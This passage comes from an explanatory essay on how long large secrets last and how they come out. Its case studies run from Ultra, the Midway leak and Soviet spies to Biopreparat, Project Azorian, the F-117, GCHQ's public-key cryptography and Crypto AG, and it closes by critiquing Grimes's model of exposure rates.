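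The British press also came close to exposing the secret. Lord Camrose, who owned *The Daily Telegraph*, found out that Boniface was a cover for codebreaking, and Smith credits his discretion with keeping the story out of the papers. In February 1945 the magazine *CHESS* reported that a team from Bletchley had beaten Oxford University 8–4, and printed a photograph of the players with their names. They included several of Britain's best players, and a reader might have wondered why they were all in an obscure railway town.

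### What the Germans found out

In autumn 1939, German investigators already had evidence that Enigma was insecure. After defeating Poland, they found Polish decrypts of German messages. Polish mathematicians had been reading Enigma traffic for several years. Meyer writes that the Germans also captured a group of Polish codebreakers who had fled into occupied Czechoslovakia with secret papers. The prisoners admitted that their service had broken Enigma, but the interrogators could not discover how. Another captured document showed that two mathematics students from Poznań had received unusually large salaries, which suggested that they had succeeded at something important.

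The Germans reviewed Enigma and found a weakness in how operators told each other the starting position for a message. They doubted that the Poles had exploited it, because the attack seemed to need either a special machine or a long job on punch-card equipment. The Poles had built special machines. Early in 1940 the Germans changed the procedure and increased the number of plugged pairs of letters from six to ten. These changes made Enigma harder to break and persuaded the Germans that the problem was in the past.

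More evidence came later from a prisoner in North Africa, who said that the British and Americans were working together using a very large "park" of punch-card machines. Meyer suspects that the interrogators had misunderstood a reference to Bletchley Park, and nobody pursued the lead. In 1943 or 1944, two captured Polish officers also told the Germans that Poland had read Enigma before the war, but neither could explain the method. Compartmentation had kept the details from them, and the mathematicians who knew those details had escaped or avoided identification.

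The most accurate warning came in August 1943 from an agent in the US Navy Department whom the Abwehr, German military intelligence, considered its best source in Washington. The agent reported that the Allies were reading orders to German submarines. Germany had obtained the secret through espionage while it still mattered, but the submarine command logged the warning and did little about it, according to Times Higher Education's *Misplaced trust in signal security* (2007).

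German secrecy contributed to this failure. A 1940 directive from Hitler restricted information to those who needed it for their work. The navy therefore seems not to have known about the Polish case when it assessed its own ciphers, while the cipher experts of the armed forces high command did not know about the Abwehr's report from Washington. Bad relations could also keep information from being shared, even where no order restricted it. An army officer who held the captured Polish papers told a senior colleague at the high command that they proved Enigma had been broken, but never let him see them.

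*Search for Security*, which examines several surviving inquiries by the German navy, finds that the investigators used flawed methods and would not seriously consider rather obvious signs that Enigma had been broken. They preferred to blame spies and, above all, superior Allied radar. Such explanations were hard to rule out, since the Allies did have good radar and could capture keys. The Allies also did not read every message, so an investigator looking for a consistent pattern of betrayed messages would have had trouble finding one. According to Ratcliff's *Delusions of Intelligence*, Bletchley worked on more than 100,000 messages in March 1944, not counting naval Enigma, and solved the keys for 62% of the air force's traffic but only 30% of the army's.

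Historians differ on how confident the Germans remained. Ratcliff writes that their many internal investigations all certified the ciphers as secure. Meyer found more doubt in captured papers than in what senior officials said after the war. The German navy conceded that the Allies had probably read its submarine ciphers for a short time in 1943, but concluded that this required captured or stolen keys. In 1944 a lieutenant named Frowein showed that an attacker could recover a key from 50 letters of correctly guessed text. The navy decorated him and ordered new rotors, but too late to make much difference. The German forces also moved sensitive orders from radio to cables and couriers.

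Meyer infers from this that Germany may have received an incomplete leak, perhaps through gossip among Allied staff who knew about Enigma but not Tunny. The Germans kept strengthening Enigma while trusting Tunny completely. But the Germans' own research and their fear of traitors would also explain this behaviour. They never made the simple changes that Meyer thinks would have ended the codebreaking, which is good evidence that they did not understand how it worked.

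Changing Enigma was difficult partly for practical reasons, since Germany had built about 30,000 of the machines and needed its forces to keep talking to each other. It had developed a rewirable part that would have made the machine much harder to attack, but the army considered it too much trouble and the air force used it incorrectly. An improved rotor was ready for production in February 1943, but officials delayed because they still thought Enigma was secure. They eventually ordered 12,000, which were nearly finished when the war ended.

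Ultra stayed secret in large part because of German mistakes. British rules kept the best evidence out of German hands, but enough got through that a few more interrogations, or a meeting between the right officials, might have convinced the Germans that their ciphers were broken. Meyer thought the Allies' success was "hanging by a very slender thread". Organisations that depend on a cipher have strong reasons to believe in it, and the Germans were not unusual in trusting theirs. The Royal Navy was also reluctant to change its codes when it discovered in 1942 and 1943 that Germany was reading them.

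### The Chicago Tribune's story about Midway

An American newspaper gave Japan a similar opportunity in June 1942. The US Navy had partly broken JN-25, the Japanese fleet's main code, and so learned of Japan's plan to attack Midway, an American-held island in the Pacific. On June 7, just after the battle, the *Chicago Tribune* ran a front-page article headlined "Navy Had Word of Jap Plan to Strike at Sea". It named the Japanese warships, described how they were organised, and attributed the information to naval intelligence.

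Prados (2017) reconstructs the leak from investigative files and from grand jury records that a court opened after more than 70 years. Stanley Johnston, a *Tribune* war correspondent, had survived the sinking of the aircraft carrier *Lexington* in May and was returning to America on a naval transport. Some of the *Lexington*'s men were helping in the transport's radio room when a secret dispatch arrived from Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet. Johnston first said he had overheard officers discussing the Japanese ships, then said he had found a list of the ships on a desk. Navy analysts showed that his article repeated even the mistakes in Nimitz's message.

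President Roosevelt and the Secretary of the Navy wanted to prosecute. The prosecutor, William Mitchell, soon saw problems with the case, because the Espionage Act required proof that the accused intended to harm the United States, and the Navy had let Johnston sail before he signed a promise to submit all his writing to the censors. The government dropped the espionage charge against Johnston but still asked a grand jury to indict the newspaper. Admiral Ernest King, the head of the Navy, then refused to let his intelligence officers testify, because a trial would keep the story in the news and give Japan more chances to notice it. The jurors never heard why the article mattered, and they refused to indict anyone.

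The attempt to punish the leak had already spread it further. *Time* wrote that the *Tribune* had obviously given nothing away by describing Japan's fleet to the Japanese, and that the government would not say what the real secret was. On September 1, Representative Holland revealed it on the floor of the House, saying that the *Tribune* had informed Japan that the Navy knew its code, and that the Japanese had changed the code soon afterwards. A New Zealand newspaper printed his remarks under the headline *Enemy's Lost Code*.

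Holland was probably wrong about the effect. Japan regularly changed its codebooks and the tables it used with them, and the NSA lists several such changes before the *Tribune* article, including one three days before Pearl Harbor. The historian Elliot Carlson, interviewed in *1942 Tribune story implied Americans cracked Japanese code* (Rosenberg-Douglas, 2017), concludes that none of the later changes resulted from the article. Japan kept using versions of the same code until the end of the war, and Carlson argues that it would have replaced the system entirely if it had known the code was broken.

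He infers what Japan knew from what it did, but a government can receive a true report and decide not to believe it, as Germany did with the Washington agent's. An FBI review found that Japanese diplomats had had little access to American newspapers before they sailed home on June 18, so Tokyo may have missed the original article. By September, though, newspapers on two continents had printed the secret, and any careful reader could have learned of the American codebreaking, though Japan apparently did not.

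### What Moscow knew

John Cairncross, the probable source of Moscow's first warning about the British bomb, went to work at Bletchley in 1942. He translated German messages and secretly gave decrypts to Soviet intelligence until he left in 1943. The decrypts included Tunny messages that may have helped the Soviet army prepare for the Battle of Kursk that summer. Britain was officially sharing some Ultra intelligence with its Soviet ally, but it disguised the source. Cairncross supplied the original text, which left no doubt about the source.

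Cairncross could do this because translators had to read the messages. Smith writes that the codebreaking and translation sections kept much of their relaxed university culture even after the machine sections came to resemble a factory. Cairncross remembered "an adolescent jocularity which recalled college days". As at Los Alamos, the spy worked among the educated staff who could see what the whole effort produced, while thousands of machine operators had far less to betray.

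Moscow had other sources with access to Ultra. Anthony Blunt, an officer of MI5, the British security service, passed on intelligence from deciphered German messages. Kim Philby, another Soviet agent, read German decrypts as part of his counter-intelligence work at MI6. Neither man worked at Bletchley, so even close monitoring of the agency's own staff could not have protected the secret from the people who received its reports.

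The Soviet Union therefore knew about Ultra during the war, while Germany failed to recognize it and the British public heard nothing. Moscow kept quiet, partly because the intelligence was helping to defeat Germany. Cairncross confessed to British investigators in 1964, and the public learned of his spying in 1979. For decades, anyone relying on the public record would have thought Ultra had been kept completely secret. An exposure rate calculated from Bletchley depends on whether the Soviet discovery is counted.

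### The silence after 1945

After Germany's defeat, Britain no longer needed to hide Ultra from it. The government still wanted to protect its codebreaking, because British and American codebreakers had turned to the Soviet Union and other countries were using cipher machines. RUSI's *Poland's Decisive Role in Cracking Enigma and Transforming the UK's SIGINT Operations* treats the wartime effort as a forerunner of GCHQ, the technological agency that took over the work after the war. Publishing the story would have shown what such an agency could do. Soviet intelligence already knew that Britain had read Enigma and Tunny, so secrecy hid less from Moscow than officials probably believed. It could still conceal later methods and keep other governments from doubting their own machines.

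A popular explanation for the three decades of secrecy is that Britain gave or sold captured Enigmas to former colonies and other states without telling them that it could read the messages. ScienceBlogs' *Did the British sell Enigmas to third world countries?* reports that Mark Baldwin, a British expert on the machine, found several books repeating the claim but no evidence for it. When he asked a group of specialists, they could point only to 30 Enigmas that reached Israel after the war and one that a collector had acquired from Argentina. No one has identified which countries supposedly bought the machines, or which models they received. Britain had about 170 captured Enigmas, perhaps more, so the story is possible, but it is too poorly supported to explain the secrecy.

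The former staff also had personal reasons to stay silent. The Official Secrets Act still applied to them, and talking could have led to prosecution. Many had promised never to speak and did not think the end of the war released them from that promise. The historian Christopher Andrew, whom Smith cites, attributed much of the long silence to the traditions and security culture of British intelligence. Loyalty and fear of the law are difficult to separate, since both led people to say nothing. Few of them had a strong motive to speak, because they had helped to win a popular war and most did not think they were concealing a wrong.

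The first important disclosures came from countries where the British rules did not apply. In 1967 the Polish historian Władysław Kozaczuk published a book in Polish about his country's prewar success against Enigma, which attracted little attention in the West. Gustave Bertrand, a French intelligence officer who had worked with the Poles, published his account in 1973. The Germans had arrested him during the war, but he had told them nothing about Enigma. *The German Enigma Cipher Machine* points out that the British journalist Malcolm Muggeridge, who had served in wartime intelligence, also mentioned the breaking of Enigma in memoirs published in 1973.

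By then the British government was struggling to contain the story, and it allowed Winterbotham to publish *The Ultra Secret* in 1974. He wrote largely from memory and made mistakes, but the book was the first popular account in English and made Ultra famous. Many technical records remained closed. Germany's wartime code makers now accepted that the Allies had broken Enigma, almost 35 years after the German army had found the first decrypts in Poland.

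## Other large secrets and how they ended

The people who kept the bomb and Ultra secret were trying to win a war. In peacetime, staff change jobs, travel abroad and have more time to ask whether their work is right. The five secrets below date from the Cold War, and one lasted almost thirty years after it ended. Historians can often estimate how many people worked on a secret programme, but none of these five secrets has a good count of the people who knew about it.

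| Secret | People in the know | Years kept | Kept from | What ended the secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biopreparat, a Soviet germ-weapons network | Unknown; tens of thousands of staff, few of whom saw the whole | About 17 (early 1970s to 1989) | Western governments and the public | A senior scientist defected, and a second followed in 1992 |
| Project Azorian, the CIA's salvage of a Soviet submarine | Unknown | About 5 (around 1970 to 1975) | The Soviet Union and the public | Press reports after a burglary |
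| F-117 stealth aircraft | Unknown; about 2,650 military staff in 1990 | 10 (1978 to 1988) | The Soviet Union and the public | The Pentagon announced it |
| Public-key cryptography at GCHQ | Unknown, probably small | 27 (1970 to 1997) | Other governments, academics and the public | GCHQ published it, two decades after academics had reinvented it |
| Crypto AG, a cipher firm owned by the CIA and West German intelligence | A few executives, plus intelligence officers in several countries | 50 (1970 to 2020) | Customers, most employees and the public | Journalists obtained the agencies' secret histories |

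### Biopreparat

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development and production of germ weapons. At about the same time it began building a second network of germ-weapons facilities alongside the army's, according to *Former Soviet Biological Weapons Facilities in Kazakhstan*. The new institutes did some real civilian research, which gave them cover. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* counts five military sites and nearly 50 institutes and production plants. The plants and institutes officially belonged to the Academy of Sciences, the ministries of health and agriculture, and Biopreparat, which passed for a pharmaceutical company.

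Western governments suspected that Moscow was violating the treaty, and their suspicions grew in 1979 after an anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk, a city with a military germ-weapons plant. But they had little idea of the programme's scale until October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of Biopreparat's four main research institutes, defected while at a scientific conference in the West. The Federation of American Scientists reports that he revealed a programme ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated. Ken Alibek defected in the autumn of 1992. The University of Maryland (2013) lists him as Biopreparat's deputy director and a former head of one of its largest production plants, so he could describe manufacturing as well as research.

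Pasechnik said he defected for moral reasons. According to his obituary in The Guardian (2001), he told interviewers that for a long time he had not known his work violated the treaty. He had repeatedly tried to turn some of the research to civilian uses, and he grew more distressed as the weapons work continued. His team had made a form of plague that could survive in the air outside the laboratory, and his institute was studying how cruise missiles might spread germs. Defectors have reasons to present themselves well to the country that takes them in, but Pasechnik's rank and detailed knowledge made his account of the programme hard to dismiss.

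Pasechnik's defection resembled both espionage and whistleblowing, since he took the secret to a rival government because he thought the work was wrong. Fuchs had stayed in his job at Los Alamos, so there was no absence to notice, whereas Soviet officials would have known within days that Pasechnik had gone and could guess what he was telling the British. Even so, Mikhail Gorbachev and Boris Yeltsin both denied that the programme existed.

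Neither defector could reveal everything. Even Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearances to learn how the leadership made decisions or what the armed forces planned to do with the weapons. Raymond Zilinskas, a specialist on the Soviet programme, points out that the defectors and the Russian scientists who later spoke out described only the ostensibly civilian part. The Ministry of Defence ran the larger and more important part in strict secrecy.

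### A salvage ship and an aircraft

In Project Azorian, the CIA set out to raise K-129, a Soviet submarine that had sunk in the Pacific in 1968 and lay about five kilometres down. The agency had a huge salvage ship built, the *Hughes Glomar Explorer*, and the billionaire Howard Hughes lent his name so that the ship could pass for a commercial research vessel. In August 1974 the ship brought up part of the submarine. Soviet vessels watched the ship closely throughout the operation but did not understand what it was doing, according to Invention & Technology's *Top Secret*.

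The cover story failed on land, by accident. CIA's *The Exposing of Project AZORIAN* explains that in June 1974, just before the ship sailed, burglars broke into the offices of Hughes's Summa Corporation and took secret papers, including one that connected Hughes to the CIA and the ship. The agency badly wanted the document back and asked the FBI for help. The FBI brought in the Los Angeles police, and the search attracted attention. By autumn reporters were hearing rumours. William Colby, the director of the CIA, personally asked those who had found out to hold the story, and for a while they did. Aid's *Project Azorian* records that the *Los Angeles Times* published a first account on February 7, 1975, and that Seymour Hersh's fuller one appeared in *The New York Times* on March 19.

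Outside burglars started this chain of events, not a spy or a disillusioned employee. The hunt for the stolen paper then did much to spread the secret it was meant to protect, as the attempt to prosecute the *Chicago Tribune* had done. The Soviet government learned of the salvage from the newspapers along with everyone else, so the CIA had to abandon a second voyage to recover the section it had lost.

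But publicity did not end all the secrecy. In *The Glomar Explorer in Film and Print*, the CIA historian David Robarge calls the agency's role one of its "most open secrets" after 1975, but notes that confused and inaccurate versions of the story soon appeared. The CIA's own history, released in 2010, still left out exactly which parts of the submarine the agency had recovered, according to The Moscow Times' *CIA Admits Cold War Salvage of Soviet Nuclear Sub*.

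The F-117, the first combat aircraft designed around avoiding radar, was hard to hide. According to *The Black Jet* in Air & Space Forces Magazine, the US Air Force decided to develop it in December 1978, and it first flew in June 1981. Pilots flew it at night from a remote airfield at Tonopah, Nevada. The Los Angeles Times reported in 1990 that about 2,650 military staff supported the aircraft, most of whom lived around Las Vegas and commuted to the base. The number may have been lower before the Air Force announced the aircraft's existence. Security was strict enough that the wife of Colonel Al Whitley, one of the pilots, learned about the squadron from the television news, according to *The Secret Doings at Tonopah* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 1993).

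The Pentagon confirmed the existence of its stealth fighter on November 10, 1988, and released one murky photograph (Los Angeles Times, *Pentagon Ends Long Silence on Stealth Fighter*, 1988). By then the press had been speculating about the aircraft for years, and three had crashed. Aviation experts later argued that officials had picked a photograph that disguised the aircraft's real dimensions. The public did not get a good look at the aircraft until April 1990. The Pentagon had thus acknowledged the aircraft while still protecting the details of its design.

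The Air Force ended the secrecy for a practical reason. It said in a press release, reproduced in HarpGamer's *Nighthawk Memories*, that commanders could fully integrate the aircraft into their operational plans with the programme in the open. A weapon is of limited use in a war if most planners have never heard of it. A company might likewise gain from ending secrecy if it wanted all its engineers to work with its best AI model.

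### How GCHQ lost a lead without a leak

With a cipher such as Enigma, someone has to deliver the secret key safely to both sides before they can communicate. In 1970 James Ellis, who worked at GCHQ, Bletchley Park's successor, wrote a paper arguing that this was not strictly necessary. A receiver could publish one key for enciphering messages and keep another for deciphering them, so that even someone they had never met could send them a secret message.

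Ellis did not have a practical method, but his colleague Clifford Cocks found one in 1973. It relies on the fact that multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, while recovering them from the product is extremely hard. The receiver gives out the product and keeps the primes secret. Another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, worked out how two people could agree on a shared key over a line that others might be tapping. GCHQ called the idea "non-secret encryption" and kept it classified.

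Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, two American researchers, published the idea in 1976. They did not know about the British work, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie*. A year later Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman described a practical method, now called RSA after their initials. It was essentially the method Cocks had found. GCHQ did not reveal that it had been first until December 1997, when it began publishing six internal papers on the internet. Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers* reports that Diffie accepted the claim that the invention had happened in parallel.

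GCHQ kept its work from the public for 27 years, but its lead over academics lasted only about six years from Ellis's idea and four from Cocks's method. For the remaining two decades, the agency was mostly hiding that it had been first. Diffie heard about the British work before GCHQ announced it, but long after he had published his own. The academics did not know they were competing with GCHQ. They had a similar problem and the mathematics to solve it, and vetting and compartmentation inside GCHQ could not have stopped them from solving it.

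The public researchers who independently discovered the same kind of encryption went further than GCHQ. Bruce Schneier, in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption*, notes that the British had not seen their discovery as a solution to the problem of distributing keys, and had not thought of digital signatures, which let a reader verify who wrote a message. These needs are obvious in business and private correspondence but not in a military network. Ellis, in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption*, defended GCHQ's secrecy by arguing that cryptography, unlike other sciences, is most valuable when potential opponents know least about it. But that secrecy also meant that nobody outside GCHQ could point out what the discovery was good for.

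Public-key cryptography is a clear example of a lead ending through independent rediscovery, but rediscovering it took only a few people with pencils. Reproducing a leading AI system would also take a very large number of chips, so far fewer groups could catch up by accident.

### Crypto AG

Open research in cryptography eventually weakened another secret, although it took much longer. Crypto AG was a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries. In 1951 its founder, Boris Hagelin, agreed over dinner in Washington to sell his best models only to countries the United States approved of. In June 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly bought equal shares of the company. Most of what is known about this comes from a CIA history and a BND oral history that reporters obtained. *For decades, CIA read encrypted communications of allies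 and adversaries*, the Daily Herald's reprint of a *Washington Post* investigation, is based on those two histories.

The NSA, the American codebreaking agency, had designed the inner workings of Crypto's first electronic machine before the purchase. Such a machine disguises a message by mixing it with a long stream of characters that look random. In the rigged machines, the stream repeated soon enough for the NSA's computers to find the pattern, sometimes in seconds. Friendly governments got a secure version. Crypto Museum's *Operation RUBICON* gives a 1977 estimate that the NSA was reading about 57% of the enciphered messages it intercepted and would have read at most 29% without the company.

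The company had more than 250 employees by the mid-1970s, and most had no idea who owned it. On the first board after the sale, only Sture Nyberg, who ran the company, knew about the CIA. Later chief executives also knew, as did a few technical staff. When the partners brought in Motorola to help with a new machine, they told Motorola's chief executive that American intelligence was involved but led him to believe that the German company Siemens owned the business. Several governments also knew or guessed. The Americans briefed the British, the Swedes probably learned from people inside the company, and the French had tried to buy it.

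The secret was hardest to keep from the engineers who worked on the ciphers. In 1978 the company hired Mengia Caflisch, whom NSA officials considered "too bright to remain unwitting". She and a colleague, Jürg Spörndli, became convinced that they could break one model by comparing 100 characters of a message in plain and enciphered form. Caflisch later designed a cipher that the NSA feared it could not read. Managers noticed only after 50 machines had been built with it, and they sold those machines to banks. The chief executive, Heinz Wagner, eventually told some of the researchers that the company "was not entirely free to do what it wanted". They took this to mean that the German government was restricting exports or designs, and they asked fewer questions.

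Peter Frutiger, the head of research, had gone further and repaired weak machines for the Syrian army without permission. Syrian messages suddenly became unreadable, and Wagner fired him in 1977. The NSA and the CIA were furious with Wagner because they thought a resentful former employee was more dangerous than a difficult current one. The NSA even tried to find Frutiger another job without his knowing. In 2020 Frutiger gave a Swiss newspaper a different account, saying that he had known the whole secret, had worked with American intelligence, and had quit because he no longer wanted to help rig the machines.

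### Why suspicion did not stop the sales

Crypto's customers also got hints from outside the company. In 1986, after a bomb killed three people at a Berlin nightclub popular with American soldiers, President Reagan said the United States had irrefutable evidence against Libya and described what Libya's East Berlin embassy had reported to Tripoli. Iran, which knew that Libya used Crypto's machines, began to worry about its own.

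In March 1992 Iran arrested Hans Bühler, one of the company's best salesmen. The *Post* treats this as Iran finally acting on its suspicions. Crypto Museum doubts it, because the charges never mentioned rigged machines, and the CIA later concluded that Iran probably wanted someone to exchange for an Iranian held in Switzerland. Bühler spent nine months in custody, and the BND secretly supplied the million dollars that freed him. He did not know the secret, so he could not reveal it under interrogation, but the questions made him suspicious, and he went to the press with his suspicions when he got home.

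Over the next few years much of the story appeared in print and on television. In 1994 Bühler and Frutiger appeared in a Swiss television report, which hid Frutiger's face, and a journalist published a book about the case. Federal police examined some machines and found no evidence of tampering. In December 1995 *The Baltimore Sun* published details from 1975 meeting minutes that listed an NSA employee by name. *Der Spiegel* ran a similar story in 1996.

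At least six countries cancelled or suspended their contracts, including Argentina, Italy, Saudi Arabia, Egypt and Indonesia. Iran, which had arrested the salesman, started buying again almost immediately. It may not have believed the reports, or may not have found a better supplier, since Western agencies had influence over many of Crypto's competitors. Michael Grupe, Wagner's successor, went on television to deny what he knew to be true, and the CIA's history suggests that his denial may have saved the operation.

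Earlier denials had worked as well. The partners designed the weaknesses to look like mistakes in manufacture or use. When Argentina complained after the Falklands War of 1982, the company sent Kjell-Ove Widman, a Swedish mathematician who secretly worked for the CIA and the BND. He told the Argentines that the NSA had probably broken an outdated speech scrambler they used, but that their main cipher machine was unbreakable, and they kept buying from the company.

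The reports of the 1990s therefore exposed Crypto AG to only some of its customers. Some took the warning seriously enough to leave. Iran kept using the machines despite the published accusations, and American codebreakers could go on reading its messages. The Soviet Union and China had never bought the machines, because they suspected the company's Western ties, although they had less evidence than Iran did in 1995.

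The scare made the BND fear a scandal among Germany's European allies, and it sold its share to the CIA for about $17 million. The CIA continued alone until 2018, although the operation was losing value. By the late 1980s, academic debate about public-key cryptography had taught more people how to examine a cipher, so it was becoming difficult to rig one without an expert noticing. Customers later turned to encryption software that anyone could obtain.

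On February 11, 2020, the *Post* and German and Swiss broadcasters published findings that fully exposed the operation. The National Security Archive says the reporters obtained the two agencies' histories through a leak. Many of the allegations were 25 years old, but the histories were the owners' own account, and officials did not dispute their authenticity. The CIA had already ended the operation by then.

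A parliamentary inquiry found that Switzerland's intelligence service had known since 1993 that foreign agencies were behind the company, and had benefited from the arrangement. According to SecurityWeek, the inquiry found that the government itself learned of it only in late 2019. The report of the Swiss Parliament (2020) says that the defence ministry informed the Federal Council, the country's cabinet, in November 2019, when reporters were already investigating.

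### Knowledge, motive and belief

Staff size does not explain how long these secrets lasted. Biopreparat had by far the largest staff, yet its secret lasted more than three times as long as that of the CIA's salvage operation. Five cases are too few to separate the possible causes, which overlap, but they suggest why some secrets lasted longer than others.

A motivated rival threatens a secret if it can reach the people who know it. Soviet intelligence wanted the atomic bomb and could approach sympathetic scientists in an open society. Western agencies badly wanted information on Soviet germ weapons, but they seem to have made little progress until Pasechnik defected. GCHQ could keep its invention secret more easily because nobody else knew it existed or was looking for it.

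Moral objection was just as uneven in its effects. At Crypto AG, several engineers disliked what they suspected, and Spörndli later said that they had cheated their customers, but most of them could not prove it. The people with proof were mainly executives and advisers whom the partners had chosen partly for their loyalty to the West, and Widman called the work his mission in life. The objectors were not the people with proof, with the possible exception of Frutiger. Pasechnik objected and had proof, and he could also travel. American airmen in the F-117 program had little reason to object to a weapon built to defend their own country.

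Besides limiting what a spy can deliver, compartmentation can keep employees from realising that there is anything to object to, because each sees only a small part of the programme. Pasechnik said this of his own early years. It works less well on technical staff, whose job is to understand what they are building. Crypto's engineers were skilled enough to notice the flaws, which the company could have prevented only by hiring less skilled engineers.

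An insider with a motive to talk must also be believed. Pasechnik had run an institute and could describe its work in detail, and Western governments already had reasons to distrust Moscow. Bühler was a salesman with a grievance, and his former employer flatly contradicted him. A disclosure is much more likely to count as exposure if it comes with documents, comes from someone senior, or confirms what the listener already fears than if it is an accurate guess from someone junior.

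### The secrets missing from the list

All five secrets in the table eventually became public. Secrets that are still being kept, or whose holders died without revealing them, cannot appear in such a list, so it makes large secrets look harder to keep than they are.

Parts of these cases remain secret. The CIA used money from Crypto AG to buy a second cipher company and support a third, but the histories that reporters read gave no details of either. Swiss television identified one company, Omnisec, in November 2020. Crypto Museum lists another that the agencies owned but does not name it. No defector like Pasechnik came from the military side of the Soviet germ-weapons programme. After GCHQ's announcement, Schneier said it was still unknown whether the NSA had discovered public-key cryptography independently.

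Other gaps bias the list the opposite way, towards overstating how long secrets last. If a foreign service learned about the F-117 in 1983 and told no one, the table shows five more years of secrecy than the Air Force had. Any list drawn up before 1979 would have missed Cairncross's spying at Bletchley in the same way. Programmes that leaked in their first few months are also easy to miss, because they never grew large or old enough to be famous.

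Dividing the number of exposures by the years these five secrets lasted would therefore give an unreliable rate. Including secrets that are still intact would lower it, and including undetected spying and early failures would raise it, but no one can count either group directly.

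## How the chance of exposure grows with people and years

A secret becomes harder to keep as more people learn it and as time passes. The formula for this risk is easy to derive, but it depends on the chance that one person who knows the secret exposes it in a given year. Estimates of that chance from real cases differ by a factor of more than 200.

### The basic formula

The **exposure rate**, p, is the chance that one person exposes the secret in a given year. If p is 1 in 10,000, one person has a 99.99% chance of not exposing it that year. If 1,000 people know the secret and each acts independently, the chance that none of them exposes it in a year is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%. Over five years, that chance falls to about 61%.

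In general, N people keep a secret for t years with probability (1 − p)^(Nt). The chance that at least one of them exposes it is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^(Nt) ≈ 1 − exp(−pNt)

where exp(−x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power −x. The approximation is very close when p is small.

The chance of exposure depends on people and years only through their product, Nt, the number of **person-years**. A secret known to 1,000 people for five years carries the same risk as one known to 5,000 people for one year. While pNt is well below 1, it roughly equals the chance of exposure, so doubling the headcount roughly doubles the risk. The chance reaches 50% when pNt is about 0.7 and 95% when it is about 3.

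N has to include former staff, because people who leave still know the secret. A programme that keeps 1,000 people who know the secret on staff and replaces a fifth of them every year accumulates about 7,500 person-years in five years, 50% more than if its staff never changed.

### Grimes's estimate

The best-known attempt to measure p came from a physicist who wanted to test conspiracy theories, such as the belief that NASA faked the moon landings. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, used a slightly different formula:

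L = 1 − exp(−t[1 − (1 − p)^N])

In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Ross explains the reasoning. The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one of the N people talks in a given year. Grimes treated this chance as the average number of leaks per year and put it into the standard formula for rare, independent events.

For groups of a few thousand, his formula and the basic one give almost the same answer. For huge groups, his formula caps the average at one leak a year, because it uses a probability as the yearly leak rate and a probability cannot exceed 1. By this formula, a secret known to everyone on Earth would still have a 37% chance of lasting the year. The cap is why his results for very large plots are so similar. He calculated that 411,000 people faking the moon landings would reach a 95% chance of exposure in 3.68 years, and 714,000 drug company employees hiding a cure for cancer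 in 3.17 years. The basic formula gives 1.8 and 1.0 years. Ross reports that Grimes later found that several supposed plots about COVID-19 would have been exposed within weeks. The 2016 formula cannot produce so short a time, so Grimes presumably used a different version.

Grimes estimated p from three real secrets.

| Secret | People counted | Years until exposure | Estimated p |
|---|---|---|---|
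| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.1 in a million |
| Tuskegee syphilis study | 6,700 | 25 | 4.2 in a million |
| FBI forensic laboratory | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

In 2013 the contractor Edward Snowden revealed PRISM, an NSA programme that collected internet users' data on a vast scale. In the Tuskegee study, the US Public Health Service observed African-American men with syphilis and withheld penicillin from them after it had proved to be a cure. Peter Buxtun, who worked for the service, exposed the study in 1972. Frederic Whitehurst of the FBI wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors about unsound forensic tests before he went public in 1998.

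Grimes calculated p from these numbers by assuming that each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did. He deliberately chose high figures for people and years, which lower p, and used the lowest of the three results, about 4 in a million per person-year.

He calculated that, at that rate, a group can have at most 2,521 members to keep its risk of exposure below 5% for five years, 1,257 for ten years and 125 for a hundred. Each limit is about 12,500 person-years.

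Oxford University's *Too many minions spoil the plot* (2016), the press release for the study, called 2,521 people the maximum for a plot to last five years. It did not mention that a plot of that size would have only a 5% chance of exposure in that time. At Grimes's rate, 1,000 people would need about 170 years to reach an even chance of exposure. Grimes writes in his summary that conspiracies of 1,000 or more people "quickly become untenable", but this does not follow from the rate he chose. It would follow from the FBI rate, at which 1,000 people reach an even chance of exposure in about three years.

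### The objections

Grimes also modelled groups that shrink as their members die. In one example, 5,000 people share a secret and their number halves every ten years. His graph showed the chance that the secret had come out by a given date rising to 12% after 14 years and then falling. Jonathan Jones, posting on the journal's website as nmrqip (2016), pointed out in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* that this chance cannot fall, because later deaths cannot undo an exposure. Grimes had calculated the chance of exposure by each date as if the group had always been as small as it was on that date.

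Grimes replied that the point was useful and that his mistake had understated the risk. In March, *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) replaced the formula with one that adds up the risk as the group shrinks. The curve in the example now keeps rising until it levels off at about 30%.

The correction also raised the number of participants at which the risk of exposing a single past event passes 5%, from about 650 to 1,328. The old figure covered the participants' whole lives and the new one covers only ten years, so the increase does not contradict his statement that the corrected model makes secrets harder to keep. The mistake did not affect his results for groups of constant size, including the limit of 2,521 people.

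Other critics doubted his inputs. For PRISM, he counted the NSA's entire staff of 30,000. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, suggests that the number who knew could have been in the hundreds or even the tens. If 300 people knew, the rate would be a hundred times higher, about 4 in 10,000. Snowden, a contractor, may not even have been among the 30,000. For Tuskegee, Grimes used a modern count of officers in the whole Public Health Service, though the people involved would have been mainly in its small venereal disease division. For the FBI, he used a modern count of all forensic staff, though only 28 examiners did the hair analysis at the centre of the scandal.

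Grimes acknowledged these problems but argued that his inflated headcounts made his estimate of p a safe minimum. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that Grimes looked only at secrets that came out, which biases the rate upwards. Grimes had accepted that this bias was possible and thought the headcounts more than offset it, but he could not show that they did, because nobody can count the secrets that survived. His figure of 4 in a million is therefore not a safe minimum, and the true rate for a typical secret could be higher or lower.

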